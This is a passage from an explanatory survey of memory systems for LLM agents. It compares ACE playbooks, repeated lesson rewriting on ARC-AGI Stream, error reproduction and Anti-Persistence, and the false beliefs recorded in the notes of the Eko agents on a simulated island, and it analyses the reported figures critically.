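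ACE tolerated a moderate number of bad lessons. In one FiNER experiment, a Reflector instructed to give harmful advice replaced the normal one at regular intervals. Replacing it at every fifth step lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 76.1%. Accuracy fell below the no-playbook level only when the harmful Reflector was used at every step, which lowered it to 66.7%. The normal Reflector had access to correct answers in this test, so the result may not hold for an agent that never learns whether it was right.

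The best support for ACE's design comes from a test that replaced its incremental edits with full rewrites of the playbook. The agent solved 76.2% of the ordinary AppWorld tasks with incremental edits, 67.3% with full rewrites, and 63.7% with no playbook. The 8.9-point difference between edits and rewrites is about 15 tasks, well above the noise that Jayaram and colleagues measured on the same test set.

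Jayaram and colleagues also ran ACE as a competitor to their own system. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it raised success on the ordinary tasks from 72.0% to 80.4%. This 8.4-point gain is within noise of the 9.5 points that their own lessons added. Their system reached a higher final score, 89.3%, mostly because the agents' prompts differed. The ACE version used a different template and scored 7.8 points lower before any memory was added. These results are good evidence for ACE, especially since they come from a rival team.

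However, ACE is expensive to run. In the IBM comparison, the agent with ACE processed 634,000 tokens per task, against 263,000 for the agent with IBM's lessons. Zhang and colleagues note that a provider can store its processing of an unchanged playbook and reuse it, which cut the billed cost of input by 82.6% in their test with GPT-5.1. A later method, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), replaces ACE's fixed procedure of generating, reflecting and curating with one that the system evolves itself. It reportedly reaches higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer attempts.

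### How many lessons a model can use

ACE puts its entire playbook into the context. In their AppWorld study, Jayaram and colleagues mainly asked whether every model benefits from so much advice. Their system writes one to three lessons per trajectory and merges only those that amount to the same instruction. For DeepSeek-V3.2, merging reduced 290 lessons to 191, of which 144 each came from a single episode.

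They had first asked the model for a small set of highly relevant rules. It produced 12, which read well but raised success by only 2.9 points. Using all 191 lessons raised it by 9.5 points, and sets of intermediate size gave intermediate gains. The unusual lessons that a summary leaves out seem to have produced much of the gain. The agent also became more consistent. AppWorld groups variants of the same task into scenarios, and the share of scenarios in which the agent solved every variant rose from 64.3% to 80.4%.

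Other models, each with its own lessons, gained different amounts:

| Model | Without lessons | With all its lessons | Number of lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | 207 |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% | 191 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4% | 64.6% | 87 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 51.2% | 199 |

The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, did even better with about 29 lessons per task than with all 199. The smaller set combined a fixed core of lessons that had come up repeatedly with others from tasks similar to the current one. The model averaged 55.4% over two runs, solving about seven more tasks than with the full set and using far fewer tokens.

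Jayaram and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that the right amount of memory depends on the model, though it may be true. Only one weak model benefited from selecting lessons, and they chose its best configuration by comparing four on the test set, which favours lucky results. Each model also wrote its own lessons, and a weak model may write worse ones. In that case, selection would help by leaving out bad advice rather than by reducing the amount of memory.

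The evidence that a strong model benefits from the full set of lessons is stronger. In IBM's CUGA agent, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 87.8% of the tasks without memory, 88.4% with 29 selected lessons and 93.2% with all 164. Each figure is an average of two runs, and both runs with the full set beat both runs without memory.

In a case from another IBM product, an assistant tried to submit an expense claim with a receipt in the HEIC image format, which the system did not accept, so it had to convert the receipt and submit the claim again. When it later handled a different employee's claim with a TIFF receipt, it retrieved the lesson, converted the file first and submitted the claim once. This is only an anecdote, but the lesson carried over to a file type that the assistant had not encountered in the original task.

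### Learning from corrections

In the banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues, much of the benefit depended on what the agent learned after a failure. Every version of the agent could search about 700 policy documents, so the comparison measures what memory adds to document search. After each episode, the agent with memory wrote one rule in the form "when this happens, do that". It could not save anything during the conversation, which kept confident guesses out of its memory.

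Without memory, Mistral Large solved an average of 6.4% of the requests over four rounds. With memory, it solved 10.3% when told only whether each answer was correct, and 17.0% when also given the verified solution after each failure. The 17.0% average includes the first round, when the memory held no lesson from the same request. In the last round, the agent given solutions solved nearly four times as many requests as the agent without memory did on average.

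The stateless agent failed 84 of the 97 requests in all four attempts. With corrections, the agent solved 22 of those 84 at least once. A second stateless run would probably have solved a few too, since the researchers selected these requests based on failures in a single run. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the 22, because the agent that received only verdicts solved just five. Corrections also improved Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, from 24.8% to 39.7%, so the method doesn't only help weak models.

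Mistral Large received the verified solution after every failure in the first round, yet it still failed about four requests in five in the second. It had to search for the right rule, recognise that the rule applied, and carry out a long conversation correctly. Even with the necessary documents already in the prompt, the best models succeed only about 40% of the time. The agent also did not reliably repeat its successes. When given corrections, it solved 65% of them again in the next round, compared with 88% with verdicts alone, although it had fewer successes to repeat with verdicts alone.

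The stores also helped other models. Tablan and colleagues froze the memory that each model had built with corrections and gave it to the other. With Sonnet's store, Mistral Large solved 28.9% of the requests, compared with 23.7% in its own best round. Sonnet improved from 24.8% to 31.4% with the store from Mistral Large, the weaker model. Because the rules came from these same requests, the results show that rules can transfer between models but don't test whether they transfer between tasks.

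### Mistakes that return

An agent can still repeat a mistake after storing a lesson about it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *DeepEdu-F* while developing a tutoring system for Vietnamese schools. They ran a version of ACE with Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 500 training questions from Formula. The agent failed 142 of them, and the researchers confirmed each failure against the correct answer. Of these failures, 115 (81%) resembled at least one later failure, even though the agent had been adding lessons throughout.

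The figure depends on how Nguyen and colleagues defined related failures. They converted the model's description of each error and its cause into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. They counted two failures as related if the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, exceeded 0.8. This test is loose because the descriptions all concern errors in financial calculations, often in similar phrases. The researchers do not report how often two unrelated failures would pass it.

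A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose any two of the n = 142 descriptions had the same small probability p of passing the test, independently of the others. The expected share of failures with at least one later match would be

$$1 - \frac{1-(1-p)^{n}}{np}$$

This equals 81% when p is only 3.7%. An early failure has more than a hundred later ones to match, so at least one match by chance is likely. The same assumption predicts that about a fifth of the failures would have five or more later matches, but 51% did. The failures therefore form groups, though a group might share a topic or a stock phrase rather than a mistake. The researchers also didn't count recurring failures without a playbook, so the lessons may have prevented some repetition.

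Their other experiment shows more clearly the risk of a store that only grows. On FiNER, the same small model could add entries but never revise or remove them, and the researchers had switched off ACE's clean-up step. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked at 57.0% after 150 training steps and fell to 6.9% after 1,000, when the playbook had 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens. By then, the harness could not extract an answer from the agent's output on 72% of the held-out questions, which suggests that the volume of advice kept the agent from following the task's instructions. ACE's designers, using a much larger model with clean-up, saw almost no difference between limits of 10,000 and 100,000 tokens.

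Nguyen and colleagues then let the Curator change the playbook in other ways. They picked the best version of each playbook on separate validation questions, which avoids the late collapse, and measured accuracy on the test questions:

| What the Curator could do | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Add entries only | 53.6% | 70.0% |
| Add and rewrite | 56.0% | 76.0% |
| Add and merge | 60.0% | 78.0% |
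| Add and delete | 59.5% | 73.0% |
| All of these | 54.0% | 74.0% |
| All of these, and the Reflector sees similar past failures | 59.7% | 80.5% |

Each kind of maintenance helped, but using all of them together helped less than merging alone, perhaps because the small model had trouble choosing among so many operations. Showing the Reflector earlier failures that a check had confirmed made up most of the shortfall, perhaps because it could then connect a new mistake with earlier attempts to fix it. Each result comes from a single run, so the order of the middle rows may be partly due to chance.

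## ARC-AGI Stream: what repeated rewriting does to stored lessons

An agent's playbook may get worse because it draws on flawed experience, since a model that is never told the right answer can draw lessons from its own mistakes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* by giving the model correct solutions to learn from. (The Zhang who led the work on ACE is a different person.) After GPT-5.4 had repeatedly rewritten its lessons from those solutions, it failed on problems it had solved without any memory.

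### Puzzles with known families

In an ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Zhang and colleagues built ARC-AGI Stream, a benchmark in which a program generates such puzzles. Each puzzle combines one of six families, which determine the objects to act on, with one of seven operations, such as recolouring, mirroring or shifting. One family selects the largest object, for example, and another selects everything inside a hollow frame. The model answers with a short Python program, and the harness runs it on test grids.

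Because the researchers know which family each puzzle belongs to, they can tell when a model draws a single lesson from unrelated puzzles.

The agent has one store for episodes, each a puzzle with its solution, and another for lessons, which state when to use a strategy and what its steps are. The model can *retain* an episode unchanged, *delete* an entry, or *consolidate* episodes by turning them into a new lesson or merging them into an existing one. In the forced version of the experiment, the model must consolidate in every round and keeps no episodes for the next. In the automatic version, it chooses among the three actions. Another version allows only retaining and deleting.

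The researchers also varied how much the model sees when it consolidates. Let τ₁ to τₙ be the episodes and M the resulting lessons. In one-pass consolidation, the model reads all the episodes together. In streamed consolidation, it reads one episode, or a small batch, along with the lessons it has written so far:

$$M = \mathrm{Consolidate}(\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_n) \qquad \text{or} \qquad M_t = \mathrm{Consolidate}(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

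Deployed agents usually need the streamed form because their experience arrives bit by bit, but small losses compound over repeated rewrites. If a detail has a 98% chance of surviving each rewrite, its chance of surviving 50 rewrites is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

### Losing problems that the model could solve

In one experiment, GPT-5.4 first solved 19 puzzles without memory. It then went through the same puzzles repeatedly, with the correct solution available each time, and updated its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved 10 of the 19 (52.6%). This figure comes from the paper's plotted results; 54% appears as the failure rate in the abstract and as the reduced accuracy in the main text. With one-pass consolidation, the model still solved all 19 after 50 rounds.

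Choosing puzzles because a model has solved them exaggerates any later decline, since it may have solved some by luck. But the one-pass version used the same 19 puzzles and showed no decline, so luck is unlikely to explain a loss of nine. A larger replication, with ten complete runs and 33 puzzles, gives a better estimate:

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved in at least one of ten runs |
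|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% | 22 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

The 20-point fall in average accuracy is well beyond the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 5 points. The last column is less reliable. The 33 puzzles appear to be those of the original 50 that the model solved at least once in the same ten runs without memory, so the first row would have to be 33. Another ten runs without memory would probably have missed a few of them.

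After one round, the average solve rate had hardly changed, but the model could no longer solve 11 puzzles. It must therefore have solved the other 22 more often than before, in about 83% of runs. Its lessons seem to have made it better at some kinds of puzzle and unable to solve others.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from catastrophic interference in neural networks. In ARC-AGI Stream, the tasks stayed the same throughout, and the old lessons became distorted rather than fading.

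### What in the update does the damage

Another experiment restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or do while it updated its lessons. The puzzles stayed in the same order, and the table gives accuracy after 400 steps.

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Edit existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
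| Only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the episodes and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Writing new lessons with the old ones in view seems to do more harm than editing the old ones, although Zhang and colleagues call editing the most damaging single step. Forbidding edits gained 6.8 points, and hiding the old lessons gained another 20. If the model misread the first few puzzles, the lessons it stored from them will probably lead it to misread the next one in the same way. ACE avoids full rewrites, but its Curator still reads the existing playbook before adding to it, so this result may also apply to ACE.

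Deleting lessons helped, as it did when Nguyen and colleagues let a small model prune its playbook. Even the best way of writing lessons scored 6.6 points below keeping the episodes, so the model lost some useful information when it first summarised a puzzle.

Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points, so the amount of text in the context did not cause the loss in accuracy. An automatic method for improving the solver's instructions recovered part of the loss by telling the solver to distrust its memory.

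### Wrong grouping

Before a model can draw a lesson from several episodes, it has to decide which ones belong together. GPT-5.4 can do this given enough time. In the automatic version, it took 71 steps and 568 puzzles to fill its store with examples of all six families. But when it had to consolidate eight new puzzles at every step, it often merged different families into one lesson.

In one run, GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles from all six families ten times, with the solutions, and finished with a single lesson, which was to find the largest object, treat it as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. The researchers then gave it a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. Without memory, GPT-5.4 wrote a program of a few lines that passed all ten tests. With the lesson in its context, it looked for a frame, found nothing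 inside that qualified, and returned an empty grid, failing all ten tests.

The lesson was a sensible strategy for the family it came from. It did harm because it was the only lesson left, and the model applied it to families it didn't suit.

### Lost conditions of application

Rewriting a lesson can also remove the description of when to use it. In an ALFWorld experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote ten pieces of advice from 768 successful episodes, and the small model GPT-5-nano then rewrote them 200 times as new episodes arrived. By the end, 21 of the 38 entries began with the instruction to always light the target with the desk lamp, although only 8 of the 48 test tasks needed a lamp. The entries no longer contained the useful advice that cooling and cleaning take fewer steps than heating.

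Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of the 48 tasks with the original advice, 22 with the final version, and 19 without memory. This experiment shows that good advice can lose most of its benefit when a much weaker model rewrites it. GPT-5.4 might have preserved more of it.

Rewriting can also remove the content of a lesson. GPT-5-mini rewrote its memory 50 times while seeing only one puzzle, where the task was to recolour the largest object. The first version mentioned "max size", but the last referred to "the maximum value of a derived per-object numeric attribute", which doesn't specify what to measure.

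ExpeL's votes did not prevent this kind of drift. In one run, the top lesson began as specific advice on examining one object with another. After 200 rounds, it had become general advice to prioritise actions that advance the current goal, which any agent already does. The lesson had 99 votes, more than any other entry, because its count carried over each time the model replaced the text.

Agent Workflow Memory produced a routine of this kind on WebShop. It told the agent to go to the next page of search results until a suitable item appeared, but did not define "suitable" or set a limit. When Zhang and colleagues removed only this routine from the eight in memory, GPT-5.4-mini's clicks on "next page" fell from 421 to 181, and its perfect purchases rose from 7 to 14 in 50 attempts. GPT-5-mini's perfect purchases rose from 18 to 23. Each condition ran only once, but the change in clicking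 was just as large for GPT-5-mini, so removing the routine probably caused it.

### Overfitting to a narrow stream

If an agent sees only similar tasks for a while, its lessons can become too specific. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave a model puzzles from a single family. The model still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

One run of ACE on ALFWorld produced a lesson for tasks in which the agent heats an object and puts it somewhere. The lesson was to place the hot mug in the cabinet immediately. This treats the details of one episode as a general procedure, but other tasks of this kind involve different objects, or a countertop or shelf instead of a cabinet.

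Recent examples can also displace older ones within a lesson. In a run with 200 puzzles, GPT-5.4 wrote a lesson about keeping the objects inside a frame and noted that they sometimes have to be mirrored. It later replaced mirroring with recolouring, and in the final version it replaced recolouring with shifting. All three variations occur in the benchmark, but the final lesson mentioned only shifting.

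### Stronger models that manage their own memory

Better models might avoid these mistakes if they had full control over their memory. Zhang and colleagues tested four recent models in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, with reasoning set to the maximum. Each model could inspect, revise and delete anything in its memory.

| Model | No memory | Highest accuracy | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
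| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then declined. The researchers write that every model ended at or below its level without memory, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above it. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve and ended 10 points below where it started.

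The decline is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. The peak is the best of several measurements, so later ones would tend to be lower even if the memory had stopped changing. If the test used 50 puzzles, as other tests on this benchmark did, GPT-5.5's final loss is five puzzles, which could be chance. The 22-point declines of GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are harder to attribute to chance. These results suggest that even strong models can damage their memory when they manage it themselves.

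### Trajectories as a control

Tests of a memory system usually compare it with an agent that has no memory. Zhang and colleagues argue that a system that writes lessons should also have to outperform an agent given the episodes the lessons came from. On ALFWorld, they put the raw trajectories into the context and compared the results with those of three systems from the previous section. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

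| Model | No memory | All trajectories | ACE with reference solutions | ACE without them | Agent Workflow Memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54 | 90 | 85 | 79 | 65 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 52 | 81 | 56 | 60 | 48 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 83 | 73 | 81 | 81 |

The trajectories did better in every row. The results were closer on AppWorld, where ACE beat every version of trajectory memory with two of the four models. ACE scored 76% against 73% for the best trajectory memory with Qwen3.5-27B, and 74% against 70% with Claude Haiku 4.5. With 100 test tasks, these differences are too small to establish that ACE was better.

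To save space, however, the researchers had a model summarise each trajectory in the control. On AppWorld, for example, the agent read a prose account of each episode instead of the full record. The comparison therefore shows that separate accounts of single episodes usually worked better than lessons combined from many, not that every summary is harmful.

In the automatic version of ARC-AGI Stream, where the model could choose what to store, it also stored mostly episodes. It soon filled its episode store, which held 50 or 100 entries, and wrote few lessons. Episodes produced nearly all the benefit. Lessons alone never did better than no memory, although adding them to the episodes raised accuracy by a few points.

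### Where consolidation helped

Consolidation often helped at first. On WebShop, Agent Workflow Memory raised the success rate from 20% without memory to 64% after eight examples, and the rate fell back to 20% only after 128 examples. On ALFWorld, the lesson-writing systems beat the agent without memory in 9 of the 12 comparisons in the table above.

Consolidating all the episodes in one pass worked better than consolidating them as a stream, by 17 to 38 points on ALFWorld. Lessons drawn separately from each type of task also worked better than lessons drawn from a mixture. An agent could therefore save its episodes and consolidate them occasionally, one type at a time, instead of revising its lessons after every task. Zhang and colleagues recommend delaying and limiting consolidation in this way.

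Some systems have consolidated repeatedly and still improved. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Hippocam, an agent that repeatedly summarises its history but keeps the original messages underneath each summary, so it can open the summary and read them if it needs a detail. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Hippocam completed 97.8% of its ALFWorld tasks, compared with 78.4% for the same model without a memory system. On ScienceWorld, its average progress was 81.9% against 66.9%. On StreamBench, which supplies the correct answer after each diagnosis or tool-selection task, it scored 81.7% against 69.0%.

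Keeping the originals can't be the whole explanation, because ACE, which doesn't keep them, also improved in all three tests. It equalled Hippocam on ALFWorld and reached 91.9% on ScienceWorld. Zeng and colleagues were testing their own system and did not set out to measure damage from long-term rewriting, but their results show that decline is not inevitable over a few hundred tasks.

An agent also can't keep every episode, because the record would eventually outgrow the context. Zhang and colleagues add that whole episodes are hard to recombine. Suppose an agent has one solution that recolours the largest object and another that mirrors the objects inside a frame. To mirror the largest object, it has to separate how each solution selects objects from how it changes them, then combine the right parts, which a good general lesson would already have done.

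### Error reproduction

If a stored lesson turns out to be wrong, the obvious remedy is to delete it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that the error may come back. While the lesson was in memory, it influenced what the agent did, and the records of those episodes remain. When the model later looks for lessons in them, it may infer the same rule again. They call this error reproduction:

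$$\text{old lesson} \;\rightarrow\; \text{trajectory} \;\rightarrow\; \text{records used for learning} \;\rightarrow\; \text{new lesson}$$

Suppose the agent with the address book has stored the rule that the first page of results is the whole list. From then on, it stops after one page. Some lists are that short, so some of these episodes succeed. A developer then deletes the rule. The next time the model looks for what its successful episodes have in common, it finds that the agent stopped after one page in each of them, and it writes the rule again.

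The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is only correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least 5 points lower on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on other tasks. They then traced each new lesson to the older lessons that were in context during the episodes that produced it. In most of the six settings, lessons traced to at least one flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

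Difficult tasks could produce the same pattern without any inherited error. An agent retrieves lessons about heating objects mainly for tasks that involve heating. If those tasks are hard, every lesson about heating will seem harmful, and so will new lessons from the same tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also do not have the number of lessons in each group and did not check the totals against the original logs.

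A small experiment tested the first step, whether wrong lessons change the agent's behaviour. Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 AppWorld tasks and solved 23% without lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately false ones. The false lessons reduced the number of tasks solved by about one, much less than the correct lessons increased it. The experiment did not test whether the model would infer the false rules again from the resulting trajectories.

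### Anti-Persistence: discarding guidance after use

Wang and colleagues propose a memory design called Anti-Persistence, in which the agent keeps its trajectories and their outcomes but never stores a lesson. For each new task, it retrieves up to five similar episodes and may write advice based on them, which it deletes when the task is over. If the agent misreads those episodes, its advice can spoil that task but won't remain in memory for the next one.

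The agent can use the episodes in four ways. It can read them directly, extract a pattern of actions from successes, write an overall plan from successes, or write warnings from failures. To choose, it looks up as many as ten earlier attempts at similar tasks and scores each way of using memory, m:

$$\text{score}(m) = \hat r_m + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_m}}$$

N is the number of earlier attempts found, nₘ is how many of them used m, and r̂ₘ is the average result of those that did, weighted towards similar and recent tasks. Each result is 1 or 0, minus a small penalty if the agent had to write advice. The second term favours options with few trials, which adds the exploration that the language models lacked in the button-pressing experiments.

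In an example from Wang and colleagues, N is 10 and c is 0.5. Warnings have been used twice and average 0.65 after the charge, so they score 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19. Action patterns have been used four times and average 0.10, so they score 0.10 + 0.38 = 0.48. The agent writes warnings because they score higher.

The main experiment compared this design with agents that stored trajectories, lessons or both. Each agent collected experience from 500 training episodes and then attempted held-out tasks. The table gives the average success rate (%) over three runs, with the best result in each row in bold.

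| Model and benchmark | No memory | Reflexion | Trajectories | Lessons | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | **54.7** |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | **46.3** |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 22.8 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | **30.6** |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 87.3 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | **96.0** |
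| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | **54.0** |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 33.9 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | **52.6** |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | **98.0** | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | **53.3** |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 44.5 | 51.7 | 46.7 | **56.3** | 54.1 |

Anti-Persistence came first in seven of the nine settings. With Gemma-4-31B, it lost narrowly to Reflexion on ALFWorld and to the combined memory on ScienceWorld. ExpeL and AutoRefine, a system that scores and prunes its lessons, did not come first in any setting. Averaged over the nine settings, Anti-Persistence reached 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for trajectory memory, 49.3% for the combined memory and 49.0% for lesson memory. It needed about as many model calls as trajectory memory.

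Stored lessons still beat no memory in every row, so this experiment doesn't show that consolidation leaves an agent worse off than learning nothing. It does support the finding on ARC-AGI Stream that trajectories are usually better to keep, since lessons beat them only twice, by about a point or less.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of discarding advice, because Anti-Persistence also chooses how to use its memory. A more direct test compared it with a version that wrote advice in the same way but stored it for later tasks. On ALFWorld, storing the advice lowered success from 54.7% to 26.7% for Llama-4-Scout and from 96.0% to 92.7% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. On WebShop, success fell from 46.3% to 34.0% for Llama-4-Scout and from 54.0% to 47.3% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Llama-4-Scout, the weaker model, benefited much more from discarding advice.

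The advantage over plain trajectory memory is less secure. Using Qwen3-Coder-Next, Wang and colleagues reported results for eight alternatives to their default settings, varying the number of episodes retrieved, the number of past attempts considered when choosing, and the weight given to recent results. All eight still beat trajectory memory on ALFWorld, but on WebShop they scored between 44.7% and 50.0%, below trajectory memory's 50.7%. Only the default beat trajectory memory on WebShop, which suggests that its lead there is partly due to luck or tuning.

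Discarding every lesson also discards the good ones. On WebShop, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check each new lesson before an agent with lesson memory stored it, which raised the agent's success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they permanently added the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. GPT-5.5 could check whether a lesson was sound in general, but not whether it suited the next task.

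## Eko: false beliefs kept in an agent's own notes

Unlike agents with Anti-Persistence, most note-keeping agents keep their lessons after using them, so a false sentence can influence them for as long as it stays in the file. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, found several false sentences in the notes of agents that had spent thirty hours exploring a simulated island. They then deleted single beliefs and retested the agents, which showed how much difference those beliefs had made.

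### Thirteen agents on an island

Cloos and colleagues studied what a capable agent does when nobody gives it a task, and they conclude that its behaviour has several marks of play. They connected Claude Code to a body in a small simulated world and named the resulting agent Eko. Thirteen copies, all using Claude Opus 4.7, each spent thirty hours alone on an identical island. The island has twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and raised platforms, the tallest of which is the Spire. The agent sends text commands to move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects, and gets back a text description of where everything is.

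Each run consisted of thirty one-hour episodes. Between episodes, the harness cleared the context and restored the island to its initial state. Only the agent's files persisted. One was a log of events, which the agent could add to but not edit. Another held its knowledge, such as techniques and facts about objects. At the start of each episode, the harness put the whole knowledge file into the context, with a one-line summary of each log entry.

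Cloos and colleagues had anticipated false beliefs. They began the knowledge file with a template containing instructions for the agent to distinguish what it had verified from what it only suspected, to note what would refute a hypothesis, and to rewrite any disproven belief immediately.

### Thirty hours of notes against none

After the thirty hours, the researchers gave each agent four goals and one hour per goal in a fresh copy of the island. Thirteen agents with the same model and harness but empty memory files served as a stateless baseline and attempted the same goals.

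| Goal | With 30 hours of notes | Without notes |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar overall, but two agents reached only 4 blocks | Every agent built higher than 4 blocks |

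The island starts with enough cubes for two five-block towers. To build more, an agent must know that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. If the notes made no difference, a split of 8 to 2 or more uneven would occur about 4% of the time. That alone is only moderate evidence, but the results on the Spire support the same conclusion.

The agents had not been preparing for these goals, so this is a form of transfer. But the island had the same layout, and the notes contained exact positions. One agent's notes gave a route up the Spire in ten numbered steps with target coordinates. The experiment doesn't show how much the notes would help on a different island.

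An agent without notes could also learn during the test hour. One built two towers and declared the goal met, because twelve cubes allow no more. It then noticed an extra cube near the rock, threw the rock to see whether more would appear, and eventually completed five towers. Cloos and colleagues suggest that an hour may also be enough to learn how to build a tall tower, which would explain why experience brought no clear gain on that goal. But that doesn't account for the two experienced agents that built lower towers than every agent without notes, and something in their files may have made them worse at it.

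### Deleting one belief at a time

To find out which notes mattered, Cloos and colleagues copied an agent's files and erased every mention of one belief. They then ran the edited and intact versions five times each on all four goals. The model, the island and the remaining notes were the same, so a consistent difference in score must come from the deleted text. This is causal evidence, whereas a correlation between what agents wrote and how they scored could have other explanations, such as luckier exploration.

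They first deleted the rock technique from agent 2's files. The agent's average fell from six towers to two, the most that the original cubes allow. Its scores on the other three goals did not change, so the drop came from losing that technique, not from editing the files in general.

Agent 7 also knew how to make cubes from the rock, but it was one of the weakest tower builders. Its knowledge file contained the false claim that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. Other agents stacked blocks by placing them. When the researchers erased the claim, agent 7 built significantly taller towers.

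The researchers deleted a true belief from agent 1's notes. Six of the thirteen agents had discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it while rising in a jump, because the block inherits part of the agent's velocity. The island's designers had not known about this effect, which a coding model had added while writing the island's code. Without the note, agent 1 took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of 60 seconds. But although the note was true, deleting it also led the agent to get more objects onto the Spire than before, probably because it went back to carrying and placing them, which is slower but more reliable.

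The researchers selected these three agents, and the five runs retested the same files, not five separately acquired memories. The tests therefore show how certain sentences affected certain agents, but not how common false beliefs are or how much harm they do on average. The statistical evidence is also limited. With five runs on each side, the lowest p value the researchers' test can produce is 2/252, or about 0.008, and only if every run of one version beats every run of the other. Three deletions tested on four goals make twelve comparisons, of which about 0.6 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain all the reported effects, but only one of the three deletions removed a false belief.

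### Notes that prevent their own correction

Twelve of the thirteen agents recorded how to get onto a platform by combining a jump with a move. Agent 12 instead recorded that a jump lifted it by about two centimetres and was useless for climbing, and it labelled this claim "verified". It later added a note not to waste time on climbing, which it called a dead end.

A jump actually lifts the agent by about 6.5 metres, judging by another agent's measurements. Agent 12 may have read its position just before it rose or just after it landed, since each observation captures only a moment. It never stood on a platform during its thirty hours or in the tests afterwards, and it spent most of its time laying out pictures on the ground. The researchers did not run a deletion test on this note, so they haven't shown that the note kept the agent on the ground, though the agent did act as the note advised.

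As with the stored conclusion "API X failed", the belief itself keeps the agent from the action that would refute it. Liao and colleagues call this self-reinforcing error. A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Let p be the probability that the agent tries the avoided action in a given episode, and let q be the probability that a try exposes the error. The chance that the false note survives n episodes is

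$$(1 - pq)^n$$

Suppose q is 0.8 and 29 hours remain. If the agent has a 50% chance of trying to jump each hour, the note survives with probability 0.6²⁹, which is less than one in a million. If the note reduces that chance to 1%, it survives with probability 0.992²⁹, or about 79%. A note can therefore last even when it is very wrong, as with Agent 12's figure, which was too low by a factor of about 300.

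In the two-button example, the agent that gave up on the better button could at least see its past results. Agent 12 began each hour with a conclusion, a warning, and only brief summaries of the events behind them.

False beliefs that encourage an action are easier to correct, because the agent keeps testing them. Agent 10 noted that it could juggle two blocks without fail, then tried to extend its record to fifty rounds. It finished them in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. The agent noticed the contradiction and worked out that it had mostly been grabbing the blocks again just after releasing them. It rewrote the technique in its knowledge file, then completed ten real rounds in 30.7 seconds.

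Agents can also correct false beliefs that discourage an action, but this takes some luck or a deliberate check. Agent 9 had generalized from a failed attempt and recorded as fact that it could not place the rock. In its second hour, it tried again at a greater height and succeeded, then used the rock as a step to reach the top of the Spire for the first time. The earlier attempt may have failed because of the position it chose, since another agent found that placing a cube worked at one height but not at a slightly lower one.

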